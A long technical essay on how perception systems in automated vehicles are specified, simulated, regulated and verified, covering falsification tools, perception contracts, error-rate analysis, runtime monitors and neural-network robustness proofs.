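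Physics-based simulators add a detailed model of how light reaches the sensor and how the sensor responds to it. The British company rFpro sells one. *Simulation Just Became a Legal Requirement*, by rFpro engineer Elliot London, divides the work into the environment (weather, lighting and atmosphere), the scene (objects and how their materials interact with light) and the sensor. The company validated its camera model against theoretical and experimental data, and its lighting, fog and overcast clouds against theoretical data. Comparison with theory can show that the program follows the equations for fog, but not that the equations describe real fog. A good sensor model also doesn't increase the variety of pedestrians in the scene.

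Replay simulators reconstruct a street from recordings, often with Gaussian splats, so that engineers can drive through it again along a slightly different path. The results can look very realistic because the colors come from real photographs. However, each splat has only a position, a shape, a color and an opacity, with no label to mark it as part of, say, a pedestrian. Somebody has to add the labels, so replay loses some of the exactness that made simulators attractive as specifications. Anything hidden from the cameras during the recording is also missing or guessed.

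Learned world models, such as Waymo's Simulator, generate the scene with a neural network, so they could produce people whom no artist thought to design. However, while the label "pedestrian, 20 meters ahead" in a hand-built simulator records what the program placed there, the same label in a generated video may record only what the engineers requested. If the model draws a blurred figure or none at all, someone has to look at the image to discover that the label is wrong.

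### What simulation does better than the road

The case for simulation is strong because it lets engineers test situations that are too dangerous to stage and that cameras on the road rarely record, such as a child running out in front of a car. Engineers can create 10,000 versions of this case overnight, varying the child's speed, the light and the gap between the parked cars. They can also change one thing at a time. If the detector finds the child in a yellow coat but misses the same child in a gray one, the coat's color is the cause, whereas two real recordings would differ in many other ways. After retraining the detector, they can run exactly the same cases again.

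Simulation can also cover situations that road tests leave out. Girard-Satabin and colleagues observe that physical testing assesses a system in a particular situation only once that situation has occurred.

All of this assumes that the detector makes the same mistakes in simulation as on the road. Engineers can test this by rebuilding recorded scenes in the simulator, with everyone in the same place and the same lighting, and running the detector on both versions. The following made-up results are for 1,000 pedestrians.

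| | Missed in simulation | Found in simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Missed on the road | 10 | 40 |
| Found on the road | 40 | 910 |

The detector misses 5% of pedestrians in both versions, so a comparison of miss rates shows no gap. But the simulator reproduces only 10 of the 50 real misses. Engineers who use it to look for weaknesses will overlook the other 40 and spend time on 40 simulated misses that don't occur on the road. As in the track tests of Scenic programs, the simulation is still useful for choosing tests, since a pedestrian missed in simulation is almost five times as likely to be missed on the road as one detected in simulation.

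Comparing the images themselves is easier but less informative. Akinwande and colleagues train their world model to match the brightness of each pixel and the local structure of the image. This is reasonable for a braking problem with one large obstacle ahead. But in a busy street, a distant pedestrian might be 10 pixels wide and 25 high, or 0.04% of a 1000 by 600 pixel image. A world model could leave that pedestrian out with almost no increase in its average pixel error.

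Similar miss rates are not enough to make a proof about simulated images apply on the road. The proof would apply if every real street image had a simulated counterpart that showed the same pedestrians and differed from it by at most δ at any pixel, and if the detector gave the same answer for all images within δ of that counterpart. Researchers can prove the condition on the detector only for small δ. Girard-Satabin and colleagues cite a proof that succeeded for half of a set of tiny photographs with a δ of 0.006, or about 1.5 of 256 brightness levels. Two photographs of the same street taken a second apart usually differ by more than that. Engineers can check the condition on the simulator against a sample of recordings but cannot prove it, because it covers every real street image, the set that CAMUS was designed to avoid describing.

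### What regulators require of a simulation

Regulators accept simulation as evidence if the manufacturer shows that it is credible. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that the UN rules adopted in June require manufacturers to demonstrate compliance through simulation, track tests and trials on real roads, and that virtual testing tools must meet strict credibility criteria.

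The European Commission's 2022 regulation on fully automated vehicles had already set out such an assessment in detail. If the developers of the robotaxi whose detector missed people in low sun wanted to use simulated low-sun crossings as evidence, they would first describe their toolchain (the simulation programs and models they use together) and what they want to show with it. They would then list their assumptions and the known limitations, such as a camera model with a perfectly clean lens. Next, they would check the code for errors and vary the parameters to find out which ones affect the result most. If the height of the sun mattered far more than the color of the road, they would have to model the sun with particular care.

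After that, the developers compare the simulation with reality, using measures they choose, and have to justify how much disagreement is acceptable for their purpose. They may validate the camera model separately, together with the surroundings, or as part of the whole system. The regulation's first example of a measure is detection rate, and others include positions over time and the moment when the car starts braking. As the table of 1,000 pedestrians shows, detection rates can be the same in simulation and in reality even though the detector misses mostly different people in each.

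The developers must also estimate the uncertainty in their results and allow a safety margin for it. If the simulated miss rate could be wrong by a factor of three and the car is allowed to fail in at most one of 20,000 encounters, they would need at most one failure in 60,000 in simulation. This works only for errors they can measure, which excludes failures involving pedestrians the simulator cannot draw.

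All of this goes into a "simulation handbook", which the approval authority reviews. The authority may also carry out physical tests. The outcome is supposed to define the range of uses for which the simulation can serve as evidence. The developers must choose validation scenarios that are sufficient for the toolchain to "perform in the same manner in scenarios outside of the validation scope". No set of comparisons can ensure this, although good agreement on 200 crossings makes agreement on the next one more likely.

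The UN rules take a similar approach with fewer fixed steps. According to London, the draft required manufacturers to document each toolchain's scope, limitations, assumptions and sources of uncertainty, and to explain any differences between simulated and real results. It set no minimum fidelity. Simulation quality has to be in proportion to the risk, so a crude model may be enough for testing a parking maneuver at walking pace. London suspects the drafters avoided a threshold because a simulation's accuracy depends so heavily on how people configure it. ASAM has a group working on common measures of simulation quality. London's employer belongs to it and stands to gain from strict requirements, but London's account of the difficulty is convincing.

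On June 10, two weeks before the UN forum adopted the rules, a proposal summarized in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) called for a separate paragraph requiring manufacturers to document the scope of each simulation toolchain and identify its limitations.

This duty matters when assessors check a manufacturer's claims, because they may run some of their tests in simulation. Under guidance that the European Commission proposed in April, as summarized by GlobalAutoRegs, these tests should stay within the scope and capability of the toolchain. If a manufacturer states that its simulator has no wheelchair users, assessors who want to know how the car responds to one will have to test it on a track, using a dummy in a wheelchair. If the manufacturer never noticed the omission, the handbook will not show that a track test is needed.

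UN experts are also considering virtual tests for vehicle regulations more generally. Most of the experts at a workshop in May 2026 wanted to base these tests on the automated driving rules. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Introduction of Virtual Testing*, the experts still have to agree on uncertainties, safety margins and levels of credibility.

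## Specifying the whole vehicle and deriving what perception must deliver

Whoever builds a simulator has to decide what a pedestrian looks like. A requirement on the whole car can avoid this decision because it concerns where the car goes, not what its detector reports. Seshia and colleagues therefore suggest that engineers leave the perception component unspecified and state a precise property of the complete system, for example that a moving car keeps a minimum distance from every object.

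Anyone who knows the true positions of the car and the objects can check this property. It covers a person in a wheelchair or a bear costume without mentioning either. But somebody has to decide what counts as an object, since the car should avoid a wooden pallet but not steam from a manhole. A car that never moves also satisfies the property, so engineers need a second requirement that the car make progress.

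The best-known attempt to write out such rules for traffic is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which the driver assistance supplier Mobileye published in 2017. Its rule for following another car sets a minimum gap:

d = v_r·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v_r + a·ρ)² / (2b) − v_f² / (2B)

The rear car drives at speed *v_r*, takes time *ρ* to react, may accelerate at up to *a* in that time, and then brakes at *b* or harder. The front car drives at *v_f* and brakes at *B* at most. If both cars drive at 15 m/s, with *ρ* = 0.5 s, *a* = 2 m/s², *b* = 6 m/s² and *B* = 8 m/s², the gap must be at least about 15 meters. The rule is exact, but the car can apply it only to vehicles that its perception system has detected.

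### Searching for collisions

*VERIFAI* (Dreossi, Fremont and colleagues, 2019) presents a toolkit that searches for violations of whole-vehicle properties in simulation. The user describes a space of features, such as the positions and colors of cars, often with a Scenic program. A sampler picks one combination of features, and the simulator runs the car in that scene with its real perception software. A monitor then compares the run with a formula in temporal logic, a notation for how things may develop over time, and returns a score. If the car must stay at least 2 meters from an obstacle, a run in which it gets no closer than 3.1 meters scores 1.1, and a run in which it gets as close as half a meter scores −1.5. Some samplers ignore these scores, while others use them to pick scenes in which a violation seems more likely.

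In one test, a car had to change lanes to get around traffic cones and a broken-down vehicle. It started the maneuver when a neural network estimated that the cones were less than 15 meters away. VerifAI varied the positions of all the objects, the color of the broken-down vehicle, and the car's speed and reaction time. When the broken-down vehicle was orange, the network missed the cones in front of it, so the car changed lanes too late and crashed. VerifAI could find this failure without a requirement about orange vehicles because someone had included color among the features to vary.

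VerifAI collects the failures in a table, which engineers can search for common features. They can also add the failed scenes, or similar new ones, to the training data and retrain the network.

Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia (2017), in *Compositional Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Machine Learning Components*, used a more efficient search on a simulated emergency brake. Radar measures the distance to obstacles up to 30 meters away, and beyond that the brake relies on an image classifier to recognize a stationary car ahead. The specification requires the distance to that car to stay above zero.

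The team first simulated the brake with a perfect classifier, then with one that was always wrong. If the car crashes even with the perfect classifier, or stops in time even with the one that is always wrong, the classifier doesn't affect the outcome. It matters only at the remaining starting speeds and distances, which the paper calls the region of uncertainty. The team then varied the other car's position and the brightness to search for pictures in this region that AlexNet, an image classifier, got wrong.

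The table shows some of the results. The score is the smallest distance to the other car in meters, and it is negative if the simulated car drives through it.

| Speed and distance at the start | AlexNet | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 40 km/h, 40 m | Misses the car | −24.60 |
| 43 km/h, 45 m | Misses the car | −23.86 |
| 43 km/h, 45 m | Recognizes the car | 9.09 |
| 50 km/h, 56 m | Misses the car | −24.38 |
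| 50 km/h, 56 m | Recognizes the car | 12.41 |
| 40 km/h, 45 m | Misses the car | 7.67 |
| 45 km/h, 50 m | Misses the car | 9.93 |

The second and third rows have the same speed and distance, but the other car is in the middle of the road in one picture and to the side in the other. The last two rows show misses that did no harm.

The same team also trained a network to detect cows in a driving simulator. It reached 95% accuracy on held-out images, but the search found images that it misclassified. Most of these led to a collision when the team used them in simulated drives.

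Both searches can reveal failures but can't prove that none remain. Dreossi and colleagues suggest their method could lead to a proof if a tool covered the whole region of uncertainty, but they leave this to future work.

### From stopping distance to a detection requirement

Engineers can also work backward from the whole car to its detector, as in the shuttle example, where perception had to report obstacles by 12 meters. Suppose a car travels at 15 meters per second (54 km/h), starts braking half a second after the detector reports a pedestrian, and slows down at 6 m/s². To stop, it needs

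15 × 0.5 + 15² / (2 × 6) = 7.5 + 18.75 = 26.25 meters

The detector therefore has to report a pedestrian in the car's path by the time the car is 26.25 meters away. If the car must also stop 2 meters short of the pedestrian, the distance rises to 28.25 meters. On a wet road, where the car may brake at only 4 m/s², it needs 35.6 meters without the 2-meter margin.

At 10 frames per second, each further missed frame leaves the car 1.5 meters less to brake in. If the report comes one frame too late, the car hits the pedestrian at about 15 km/h, and if it comes four frames too late, at about 31 km/h.

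How hard this requirement is to meet depends on how far ahead the pedestrian comes into view. At 40 meters, the detector has ten frames in which to report the pedestrian in time. If a child steps out from behind a van at 28 meters, it has two. At 25 meters, even a perfect detector would report too late, so the planner has to slow the car before anyone appears. Where people might step out only 15 meters ahead, the car can drive at most 10.7 meters per second, or 39 km/h.

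This calculation also shows why an average miss rate is the wrong target. A detector that misses 10% of frames at random would miss all ten frames about once in 10 billion encounters. But if low sun hides 1% of pedestrians for the whole approach, the car fails to stop for one pedestrian in 100, even though the average miss rate may be much lower than 10%.

The derived requirement specifies when the detector must report a pedestrian, but not what counts as a pedestrian. Engineers also need a limit on false alarms.

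### Perception contracts

Perception contracts generalize this calculation. Let M(x) be the set of outputs that the contract allows in the true state x. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* gives two conditions, both for a set R of safe states that the car should never leave:

Conformance: h(x, e) ∈ M(x) for every x in R and every environment e considered

Correctness: f(x, g(y)) ∈ R for every x in R and every y in M(x)

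Here h is perception, g is the controller and f gives the car's next state. Conformance means perception stays within the contract, and correctness means the car stays safe if perception conforms.

A made-up lane-keeping system shows how the proof works. The car is d meters from the center of its lane and may be at most 0.8 meters off. Perception estimates the offset as d̂. At each step, the controller corrects half of the estimated offset, while wind and curves push the car sideways by w, which is at most 0.2 meters either way. The new offset is

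d − 0.5·d̂ + w = 0.5·d − 0.5·(d̂ − d) + w

If the estimate is never off by more than 0.4 meters, the three terms are at most 0.4, 0.2 and 0.2 meters in size, so their sum is at most 0.8 meters. A car that starts within its limit therefore stays within it forever. The contract M(d) contains every estimate within 0.4 meters of d, and the proof uses no facts about pixels, weather or the network.

*Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception*, an early version of this idea from 2021, points out two useless extremes. If M(x) contains only the network's actual outputs, it is as hard to understand as the network. If M(x) contains every possible output, the network conforms automatically, but nobody can prove that the car is safe. A good contract lies between these extremes, so that the network can meet it and it still rules out enough outputs to prove the car safe.

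Whether the network conforms to its contract is an empirical question, unlike correctness, which is mathematical. If the lane estimate is within 0.4 meters in 9,990 of 10,000 recorded images, the network has broken the contract ten times, and the proof doesn't cover those moments. Even if all 10,000 conform, images outside that sample may not. Experts also choose which environmental factors e to consider, so a contract tested in rain and fog may fail in low sun.

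The contract is useful even when perception sometimes errs. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* reverses it while the car is driving. The software estimates which true states could have produced a given output and acts on the riskiest one. If the detector puts the car ahead at 30 meters but could also give that output at 22 meters, the controller acts as if the distance were 22. In simulation, this prevented 33 of 45 safety violations by a cruise control system and lengthened the corrected drives by only 2.8% on average. The paper attributes the other 12 to imperfect conformance, since the software had learned the reversed contract from data.

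### Error rates on a taxiway

A contract is either kept or broken, but real detectors err at some rate, so another approach calculates how likely their errors are to make the whole system fail. *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) applies this approach to TaxiNet, a network in an experimental Boeing system that keeps aircraft on the center line of a taxiway. TaxiNet uses a camera image to estimate the aircraft's distance from the line and its angle to it.

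The researchers ran it on 11,108 images and counted its answers in a confusion matrix. These are the counts for the angle:

| True heading | Reported straight | Reported left | Reported right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 4,748 | 2,139 | 148 |
| Left | 91 | 2,010 | 0 |
| Right | 744 | 211 | 1,017 |

They turned each row into probabilities. An aircraft that is heading straight, for example, has a 67.5% chance of a correct reading. These probabilities replace the camera and the network in a model of the aircraft, and a program called a model checker calculates how likely the aircraft is to leave the taxiway or turn more than 35 degrees.

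One step of the published model shows how a perception error becomes a danger. Suppose the aircraft is on the center line but heading right, so the controller should turn it left. Multiplying the error rates for position and angle gives a 9.5% chance that the aircraft turns further right instead, past the limit. If the aircraft is heading left, the chance of the corresponding mistake is 0.6%. This difference is not visible in the overall accuracy for the angle, which is 70%.

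The method works for a network of any size, but it relies on the images being representative. In *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025) split TaxiNet's images into bright and dark ones. TaxiNet's accuracy for the angle was 91.25% on the bright images and 53.87% on the dark ones. Watson and colleagues then calculated the worst-case probability of failure over 40 steps for an aircraft that very probably starts on the line and heading straight.

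| Light | Probability of failure |
|---|---|
| Bright throughout | 3.0% |
| Bright, then dark | 32.3% |
| Dark throughout | 55.1% |
| All images pooled | 30.7% |

The pooled figure is ten times too high for a bright day and far too low for the dark.

The model also draws the error at each step independently, but real errors can depend on where the aircraft is. *Discovering Closed-Loop Failures of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (2022) describes an aircraft that leaves the runway because the network mistakes another marking for the center line. When the researchers covered the marking in the images, the aircraft taxied correctly. A confusion matrix averages errors over all locations, so it doesn't show that an aircraft taxiing past such a marking may get the same wrong reading many times in a row.

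Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification*, address a different weakness, which is that measured error rates are only estimates. For an emergency brake, they group detections by distance and use a range of possible detection rates for each distance band. They then widen these ranges, because a detector may do better at the near end of a band than at the far end. In a test where the car's true safety was known, their calculated range contained the true value at every band width they tried. Without the widening, the range contained it only when the bands were very narrow. The guarantee depends on the assumption that a fitted curve captures how much the detection rate changes within a band.

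### Checking detections without labels

Contracts and confusion matrices require the true state for comparison, which a car on the road doesn't have. Some errors are visible in the output alone, however. Spatio-Temporal Perception Logic, from Hekmatnejad, Hoxha and colleagues (2022), in *Formalizing and Evaluating Requirements of Perception Systems for Automated Vehicles*, can express rules such as "an object keeps its class until it disappears" or "every 3D box contains at least one lidar point". Another rule concerns objects that vanish. In simplified notation, with G for "at all times":

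G ∀x: (confident(x) ∧ away_from_edge(x) ∧ gone_in_next_frame(x)) → hidden_by_another_object(x)

If the detector confidently reports a cyclist in the middle of the image but no longer does one frame later, either something has moved in front of the cyclist or the detector has made a mistake. Finding such a mistake doesn't require an annotator.

The researchers also used this rule to check human labels in KITTI's object-tracking data and found inconsistent "largely occluded" labels in 17 of the 21 recordings. In one recording of 390 frames, the software found three suspect frames in under two seconds. In other images, a detector switched its label for the same person from cyclist to pedestrian and back.

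A detector can be consistent without being correct. One that calls a pedestrian a mailbox in every frame satisfies the rule that an object's class must stay the same, and one that reports nothing satisfies every rule of the form "all detected objects must …". Hekmatnejad and colleagues explicitly assume that the detector always detects objects. A further rule requires an oncoming car to have been present in the previous frame. This rule can expose a late detection, but only once the detector has found the car.

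In *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic*, Kapoor, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) evaluate formulas directly on a network's internal representation of what the sensors record, rather than on the list of objects. In robot manipulation tasks, the results agreed closely with the ground truth. But the terms of the formulas come from a learned representation, so the requirement again depends on what a network has learned.

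Monitors can also use a detector's internal activity to identify its errors. *TRIM* (2026) does this for 3D object detection, using activity from several frames. If the monitor has to catch 80% of the errors, its best version has a false-alarm rate of about 50%. At 95% the rate is 76%, and at 99% every version exceeds 90%. A car that braked at every alarm would hit fewer pedestrians but would brake too often to make much progress.

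## Robustness to small image changes as a substitute for correctness

Rules about consistent detections mostly compare one video frame with the next. Most research on verifying neural networks is instead about whether a network gives the same answer when an image changes very slightly. For some networks, a program can prove that the answer stays the same for every such change, which testing cannot do.

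### The norm ball

Let x be an image, written as a list of pixel values, and let ε be a small number. Geng, Le and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications*, define the norm ball around x as

B(x, ε) = {x′ : ‖x − x′‖∞ ≤ ε}

Here ‖x − x′‖∞ is the largest change in any single value, so the ball contains every image in which no value has changed by more than ε. Suppose the network F assigns x to class i, and F(x)[i] is its score for that class. The network is locally robust at x if class i keeps the highest score throughout the ball:

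∀x′ ∈ B(x, ε), ∀j ≠ i: F(x′)[i] − F(x′)[j] > 0

A common choice for ε is 8/255, which lets each value rise or fall by up to eight brightness levels. A 32-by-32-pixel color photograph has 3,072 values, so its ball contains up to 17^3072 images, a number with 3,780 digits.

Researchers adopted this robustness property partly because networks often violate it. Changes too small for people to notice can make a classifier mistake one object for another, and such altered images are called adversarial examples. Researchers also adopted the property because it is easy to write down. Given a labeled image, the formula requires the classifier to give the same label to all neighboring images, so nobody has to define a pedestrian. If the label is wrong, the formula requires the wrong answer for the neighboring images too.

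### How a program proves it

Many networks consist of neurons called ReLUs, which pass on their input if it is positive and output 0 otherwise. Once a verifier has fixed which neurons are on and which are off, the rest of the network is linear, and standard methods can check it. Geng and colleagues used Marabou, a tool that searches exactly through the possible on/off combinations, on a network with 1,024 ReLUs. That many neurons allow 2^1,024 combinations, so the search has to rule out nearly all of them without checking them individually.

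Bound propagation is faster. The verifier calculates a range for each neuron in the first layer, uses these to calculate ranges for the next layer, and so on to the output. In a made-up example, the input x lies between −1 and 1, and two neurons compute a = max(0, x) and b = max(0, −x). The right class leads by s = 1.5 − a − b, and the network is robust if s is always positive. Both a and b lie between 0 and 1, so the verifier calculates that s is at least −0.5, which doesn't prove the network is robust. This bound is too low because it assumes a and b can both be 1 at the same time, which can't happen.

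Branching on the sign of x removes the problem. If x is at least 0, then b is 0, and if x is at most 0, then a is 0. In both cases s is at least 0.5. Modern tools also replace the fixed ranges with sloping lines. In the example, a is at most (x + 1)/2 and b is at most (1 − x)/2, so their sum is at most 1, and s is at least 0.5 without branching. In a deep network these bounds are somewhat loose at every layer, so the tools branch as well. The number of branches can grow exponentially, and a verifier may run out of time before it reaches an answer.

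Randomized smoothing avoids analyzing the network's interior. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved its best-known guarantee in 2019. Their method adds random noise to an image many times, runs the classifier on each noisy copy and returns the most frequent answer. If the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ, and the classifier gives that answer with a probability of at least p > ½, the majority answer stays the same for every image within a distance of

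R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function, and the distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The formula is exact, but engineers have to estimate p from samples, so the certificate holds only with a chosen confidence, such as 99.9%.

This works for a network of any size but requires running it thousands of times per image. The radius can also be misleading. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, with σ = 0.25 and p = 0.99, R is 0.58. This allows a single value to change by more than half the scale, but if all 1.8 million values of a 1000 by 600 pixel image change equally, each may change by only about a tenth of an 8-bit brightness level.

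### What verifiers can prove in 2026

VNN-COMP, an annual contest for neural network verification tools, awards ten points for each correct proof or valid counterexample and deducts 150 for a wrong answer. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that α,β-CROWN placed first among 13 tools, solving 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track. Vibecheck, which its makers built in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, came a close second. α,β-CROWN combines sloping bounds with branching and runs on graphics processors. It had also won the year before, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025).

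The 94% solve rate overstates how well the methods work for perception, because many of the networks are small. Almost a third of the problems concern sentence classifiers with only two layers. The image classifiers in one of the harder benchmarks give a better idea of the limits. Their developers trained them specifically to be robust, and the table shows the best proven result for each type of image.

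| Images and ε | Right on the unaltered image | Right and proved robust |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 83.54% | 66.04% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 57.19% | 35.49% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 41.89% | 28.35% |

CIFAR-10 images are 32 by 32 pixels and belong to ten classes. Ordinary classifiers get well over 90% of them right, but the network trained to be robust within a ball of radius 8/255 misclassifies about 43% of the unaltered images. The verifier had up to 1,000 seconds for each image and still left 5% of all cases undecided.

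Object detectors are harder to verify because they output many boxes. The contest's YOLO benchmark, which dates from 2023, uses a cut-down version of the YOLOv2 detector on images of 52 by 52 pixels, whereas a street image of 1000 by 600 pixels is more than 200 times as large. The network proposes 845 boxes, and the property holds if at least one of them still identifies the same object with enough confidence after any permitted change. The property doesn't limit false detections, so a detector that also reported ten nonexistent pedestrians would pass. For larger networks, some of the tools offer a statistical guarantee instead of a proof.

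Verifiers also have bugs. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, although the winner gave only one. Many verification methods also assume exact arithmetic, but computers round when they run the network, and rounding can change the result for a case very close to the boundary. Ladner and colleagues eventually want to require tools to produce proofs that other programs can check.

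### One pixel of movement

Suppose a street image shows a white van with brightness 230 against asphalt with brightness 80. If the van's edge moves by one pixel, the pixels along the edge change by 150 levels, almost 19 times the 8 levels allowed by a ball of radius 8/255. A person would see no difference between the two images, but a robustness proof for the first doesn't cover the second. Even if the edge were a smooth gradient, it would have to be at least 19 pixels wide for the shifted image to stay inside the ball. Brightening the whole image by nine levels also moves it outside the ball.

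On the road, such a shift can take only milliseconds. With a typical focal length of 1,000 pixels, an edge 20 meters ahead and 2 meters to the side moves by one pixel when the car advances 20 centimeters. At 54 km/h, the car covers that distance in about 13 milliseconds. At ten frames per second, the edge moves about eight pixels between frames.

Researchers can instead define the permitted image changes through camera movement. In the contest's MetaRoom benchmark, classifiers must recognize indoor objects while the camera moves along or turns around an axis. These changes are far more realistic, but the movements have to be tiny, such as a turn of 0.00025 degrees or a shift of 10 micrometers, which a car at 54 km/h travels in less than a millionth of a second.

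In another of the contest's benchmarks, one traffic sign classifier recognizes 96% of German signs but only 88% of Belgian ones, even though the test includes only classes the two countries share. Robustness proofs for the German test images could all succeed despite this gap, because they cover only a small neighborhood around each image and much of the variation lies outside it.

### Specifications mined from the network

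Geng and colleagues measured the gap on MNIST, a collection of small images of handwritten digits, by comparing all pairs of images that show the same digit. The largest ε in the 2021 contest was 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, and for every digit, even the closest pair was clearly further apart than that. A ball of that size around a training image therefore contains no other image of the same digit. They inferred from these distances that such balls cover 0% of the test images.

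Larger balls don't solve the problem. In one of the paper's examples, changing a training image of a 1 by 0.2 makes the network classify it as an 8. Any ball around that image in which robustness can be proved must therefore have a radius smaller than 0.2, but the test image whose closest training image is this 1 lies much further away.

Their alternative describes images by which neurons in the network are on or off. Each digit has a pattern, built from its training images. The pattern marks a neuron as "on" if it is on for at least a share δ of these images, and as "off" if it is off for at least that share. Other neurons can be either on or off. The property to prove is that the network classifies every image that matches the pattern as that digit, however far the image is from any training image.

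The table gives the results for the digit 1, which has 1,135 test images.

| δ | Images of a 1 that follow the pattern | Images of other digits that follow it |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 1,124 (99%) | 8 |
| 0.99 | 959 (84%) | 0 |
| 0.95 | 456 (40%) | 0 |
| 0.90 | 126 (11%) | 0 |

A lower δ makes the pattern stricter by adding neurons to it. At δ = 1.00, the pattern is so loose that images of other classes can satisfy it. At 0.99, Marabou proved the property for the entire input space. The paper's headline figure of 84% comes from this result and applies only to the digit 1. The corresponding patterns for the other digits match between 71% and 82% of their test images, but the published proof with no distance limit covers only the digit 1.

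Geng and colleagues also combined patterns with balls. They took seven MNIST images for which the network was not robust at an ε of 0.05. When they considered only altered images that also followed the pattern, they could prove robustness for six of the seven at an ε of 0.3. Results on CIFAR-10 were weaker. At an ε of 0.12, they could prove robustness for three of seven images, and only against one wrong class each.

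In *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications*, Geng, Wang and colleagues (2024) look for patterns with as few neurons as possible, because these cover more images. They illustrate this with the region of inputs where ACAS-Xu, the collision avoidance network, should advise a weak left turn. In one type of encounter, balls around three reference points cover 4% of this region, a pattern learned from the same three points covers 11%, and a pattern learned from the whole region and then simplified covers 32%. They also found candidate patterns for VGG-19, a large image classifier, but verifying them remained impractical.

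These proofs show less about correctness than their coverage suggests, because the pattern and the answer come from the same network. If a pedestrian classifier had learned to treat mannequins as people, mannequins would probably activate the pedestrian pattern, and the proof would cover them. A network trained on digits with swapped labels could yield patterns just as easy to prove. For a single image, the proof also adds nothing to the answer that running the network already gives.

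The evidence that the pattern picks out real 1s comes from the test set, where 959 images of a 1 follow it and no images of any other digit do. This is ordinary held-out evidence, and it depends on the labels. Some MNIST test images follow the pattern of a digit that differs from their label, including one labeled 7 that the network classifies as a 1. Geng and colleagues argue that people would agree with the network in several of these cases. They may well be right, but the proof can't show whether they are.

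Patterns are more promising for detecting unusual inputs. If the network labels an image "pedestrian" but the image doesn't follow the usual pattern for pedestrians, the car could treat the label with caution. This would still require knowing how often the network is wrong when the pattern looks normal.

### Robust and wrong

A ball can also be too large. Suppose a camera records a person in a dark coat with a brightness of 22, against an unlit road with a brightness of 16. Changing the person's pixels by six levels erases the person, so the ball of radius 8/255 around the image of the empty road contains the image with the person. A detector that is provably robust around the empty road must therefore miss this pedestrian.

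Researchers call it excessive invariance when a network keeps its answer although the right answer has changed. If two images with different correct answers are at most 2ε apart, some image lies within ε of both, so no network can be both correct and robust at both. Requiring robustness at 8/255 everywhere therefore assumes that any two images that need different answers differ by more than 16 levels in at least one pixel value. That is usually true in daylight, but at night or in fog a detector may have to rely on smaller differences.

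Tramèr and colleagues demonstrated the problem in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020). They altered images so that people assigned them to a different class, but kept the changes within the range for which a classifier was provably robust. The classifier was therefore guaranteed to keep its original answer, which was now wrong. They also found that training classifiers to resist ordinary adversarial examples made them less sensitive to these changes.

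A smaller ε for dark images would help in the coat example, but it would exclude even more natural variation. The largest change in any pixel is a poor measure of whether the content of a scene has changed, so the same ε-ball can exclude an image in which a van has moved by one pixel and include one in which a person has vanished.

### Changes that people tolerate

Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022), in *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, use human vision to set how much image change a network should tolerate. If a change doesn't affect what people recognize in an image, it shouldn't affect the network either. They chose eight transformations that can occur in practice and could cause an accident: brightness, contrast, color balance, color jitter, blur, frost, noise and image compression.

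One study measures the visual change Δ that a transformation makes to an image on a scale from 0 to 1. Δ is 0 if people can't see the change or if it improves the image, and otherwise rises as the image loses visual information. About 2,000 people looked at original and altered photographs for 200 milliseconds each and decided whether they showed a car. The tolerated range for each transformation ends where people's accuracy drops significantly, which was at Δ = 0.84 for frost, 0.98 for blur and 0.48 for color jitter. These are large, plainly visible changes. The limits also depend on the type of image. People tolerated compression up to 0.94 in normal photographs but only up to 0.60 in CIFAR-10's tiny ones.

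Hu and colleagues derive two requirements from these limits. *Correctness-preservation* requires a network to be at least as accurate on images altered within the tolerated range as on the originals. *Prediction-preservation*, which needs no labels, requires it to keep its answers as often across a range of changes as it does after minimal changes. This second range is based on how consistently people kept their own answers.

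They tested 13 existing image classifiers on six of the transformations, and none could be shown with 95% confidence to meet the requirements. The gaps varied widely in size. One CIFAR-10 classifier's accuracy fell from 99.4% to 91.3% when the contrast changed, while ResNet50, a widely used classifier, fell from 99.6% to 99.1% under frost. The test is strict, because a model has to beat the requirement by a clear margin to pass. A model whose true gap was exactly zero would almost always fail, so failing doesn't by itself show that a model violates the requirements.

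For road images, these limits are much more meaningful than 8/255. They cover the kind of frost and glare that a camera encounters, and they impose no requirement once people can no longer recognize the object. However, the check is a statistical test on sampled images, not a proof. It also measures averages, so a network may misclassify some images it previously got right if it corrects its mistakes on others. A classifier that always answers "car" meets both requirements, since its accuracy and its answers never change, so engineers have to require accuracy separately, as with local robustness.

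The experiment also differs greatly from driving. Deciding between "car" and "not car" is easier than finding a half-hidden child, and a driver has more than 200 milliseconds to look and sees the scene move. A team that wanted limits for pedestrian detection would have to repeat the experiment with pedestrians and its own cameras. This is practical, because Hu and colleagues needed only 5,000 human judgments of altered images for each transformation, far fewer than the number of labels in a training set.

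### What a robustness proof is good for

Defenders of norm balls can argue that robustness is necessary for correctness without claiming that it is sufficient. If the right answer is the same throughout a ball, every correct network is robust there, so a counterexample reveals a definite error and provides an image that demonstrates it. Burton and colleagues' two near-identical video frames show such an error, and nobody needs a definition of a pedestrian to see it. The argument holds as long as someone has checked that the ball contains no image with a different right answer, which is easy for a person in a yellow coat at noon and hard for the person in the dark coat at night.

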